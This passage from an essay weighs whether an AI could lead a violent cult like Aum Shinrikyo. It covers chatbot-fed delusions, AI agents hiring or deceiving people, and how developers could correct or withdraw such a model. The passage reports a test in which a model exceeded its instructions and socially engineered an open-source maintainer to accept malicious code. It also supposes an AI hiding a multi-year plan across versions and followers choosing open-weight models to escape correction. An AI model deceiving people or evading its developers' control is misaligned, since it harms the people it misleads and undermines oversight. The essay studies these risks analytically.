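Nearly all the documented cases involve one person and one chatbot. This is a serious objection to comparing them with Aum, which needed many people to make its weapons. But a person acting alone could still turn to violence, since Chail reached Windsor Castle without anyone's help.

ChatGPT's many users make it easier to imagine a chatbot moving a group to violence, rather than one person. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that it had over 800 million weekly users in September 2025. If one in ten million would obey a chatbot's order to hurt someone, an invented rate, that would be about 80 people, several times as many as Aum had in its inner circle. But they would live in different countries and speak different languages, and each might be devoted to a different persona. Something would have to bring them together and give them a common belief.

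Attachment to chatbots has already brought some users together. In 2025 people gathered in online forums to share messages from chatbot personas that claimed to have awakened. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model that August, users campaigned to get it back, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Neither this consumer protest nor a strange belief is evidence of coming violence. Shared experience can also help people leave. The Human Line Project, which supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, is a community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI.

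Members of existing groups have already found each other. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment. In those cases, humans supply the cause and use AI to find or persuade recruits.

### Hiring and deceiving people

An AI might not need followers to get something done in the physical world. Krook argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could commit crimes by hiring people through ordinary job platforms. The workers might not know what they were part of. A site called RentAHuman already lets AI agents advertise jobs for people. One agent advertised for someone to meet a man outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook concedes that the site is opaque and that some users call it a scam.

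An AI could also deceive people into helping it without paying them. The UK AI Security Institute describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a security challenge. It used social engineering to try to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such an attempt can work if the maintainer briefly trusts the model, even without being devoted to it.

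Hiring or deceiving people is clearly easier than founding a religion when the jobs are small and look harmless. It works less well as a job gets stranger or more dangerous, because a hired worker who smells chemicals or recognises a weapon can leave and call the police without fearing for their salvation. Aum used both outsiders and followers, and kept the most sensitive work for trusted members. An AI could do the same, using devoted followers only where the purpose was impossible to hide.

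In one case Krook imagines, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hires people to run it and invents a fringe religion to inspire them. Aum's religion also brought in money and cheap labour.

### Patience instead of decline

Some human leaders became more dangerous as they lost their health or their control over followers. An AI does not age, so approaching death would give it no reason to hasten the end of the world. If personal decline caused much of the violence, an AI leader should be safer in this respect.

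The same patience could make an AI leader more dangerous if it tried to build weapons. Haste spoiled Aum's nerve gas factory and left the group with a weak batch for the subway attack. A more patient leader might have avoided both mistakes, and outsiders would have had fewer smells and disappearances to notice. Danzig and colleagues thought Aum needed time more than anything else.

There is no direct evidence for or against this scenario. It requires an AI with a goal that violence would serve, and the chatbots in these studies showed no such goal. They mostly went along with what distressed people were already saying. Aum's leaders worked on weapons for about five years. Developers now replace their models often, so an AI with a secret plan lasting years would need some way to pass it from one version to the next, or human followers who kept it going.

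Those followers could also bring back the problems of decline, because they would grow old, quarrel and run out of money even if the AI did not. They might become desperate to see a promise fulfilled. An AI that predicted the end of the world would face a legitimacy crisis when the date passed, as a human prophet would.

### Correcting or withdrawing a model

Developers can change a model in a way that police could not change Koresh's beliefs. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, models were far less effective at promoting conspiracies when instructed to give only accurate information. One powerful model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. The tests by Au Yeung and colleagues also suggest that developers' choices matter, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded very differently to the same messages.

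This is the best reason to think that an AI leader would be easier to stop than a human one, but it doesn't apply once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then keep a copy, remove its safeguards and run it privately. A group that feared losing its leader would have good reason to choose such a model.

Withdrawing an AI may also look like murder to people who think it is alive. Many of the users Moore and colleagues studied worried that someone would erase their chatbot, and these fears seemed to feed delusions about AI companies. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe a 35-year-old man whose attachment to a chatbot turned into delusional grief when the service changed, and then into aggression against his family and the police. Far more people have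 presumably lost a favourite chatbot and only complained, so violence after a withdrawal is probably very rare.

A sudden shutdown of the AI could be more dangerous if the group already expected persecution, because the company would be doing what the group had predicted. The raid at Waco seemed to confirm Koresh's teaching in much the same way. Members might also go on without their leader, as Solar Temple members did in 1995 and 1997. Advance warning and a gradual change might reduce the risk, but nobody has tested this on a devoted group.

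A developer could change what an AI leader tells its followers, an option the FBI lacked at Waco. The sieges in Arkansas and Montana ended after someone the members trusted approved a surrender, and a corrected model could in principle do the same. Its followers would first have to accept that it was still the same leader. Some of the users in Moore and colleagues' study had rituals to check that a chatbot was still "theirs", and one that suddenly told them to give up might fail such a check.
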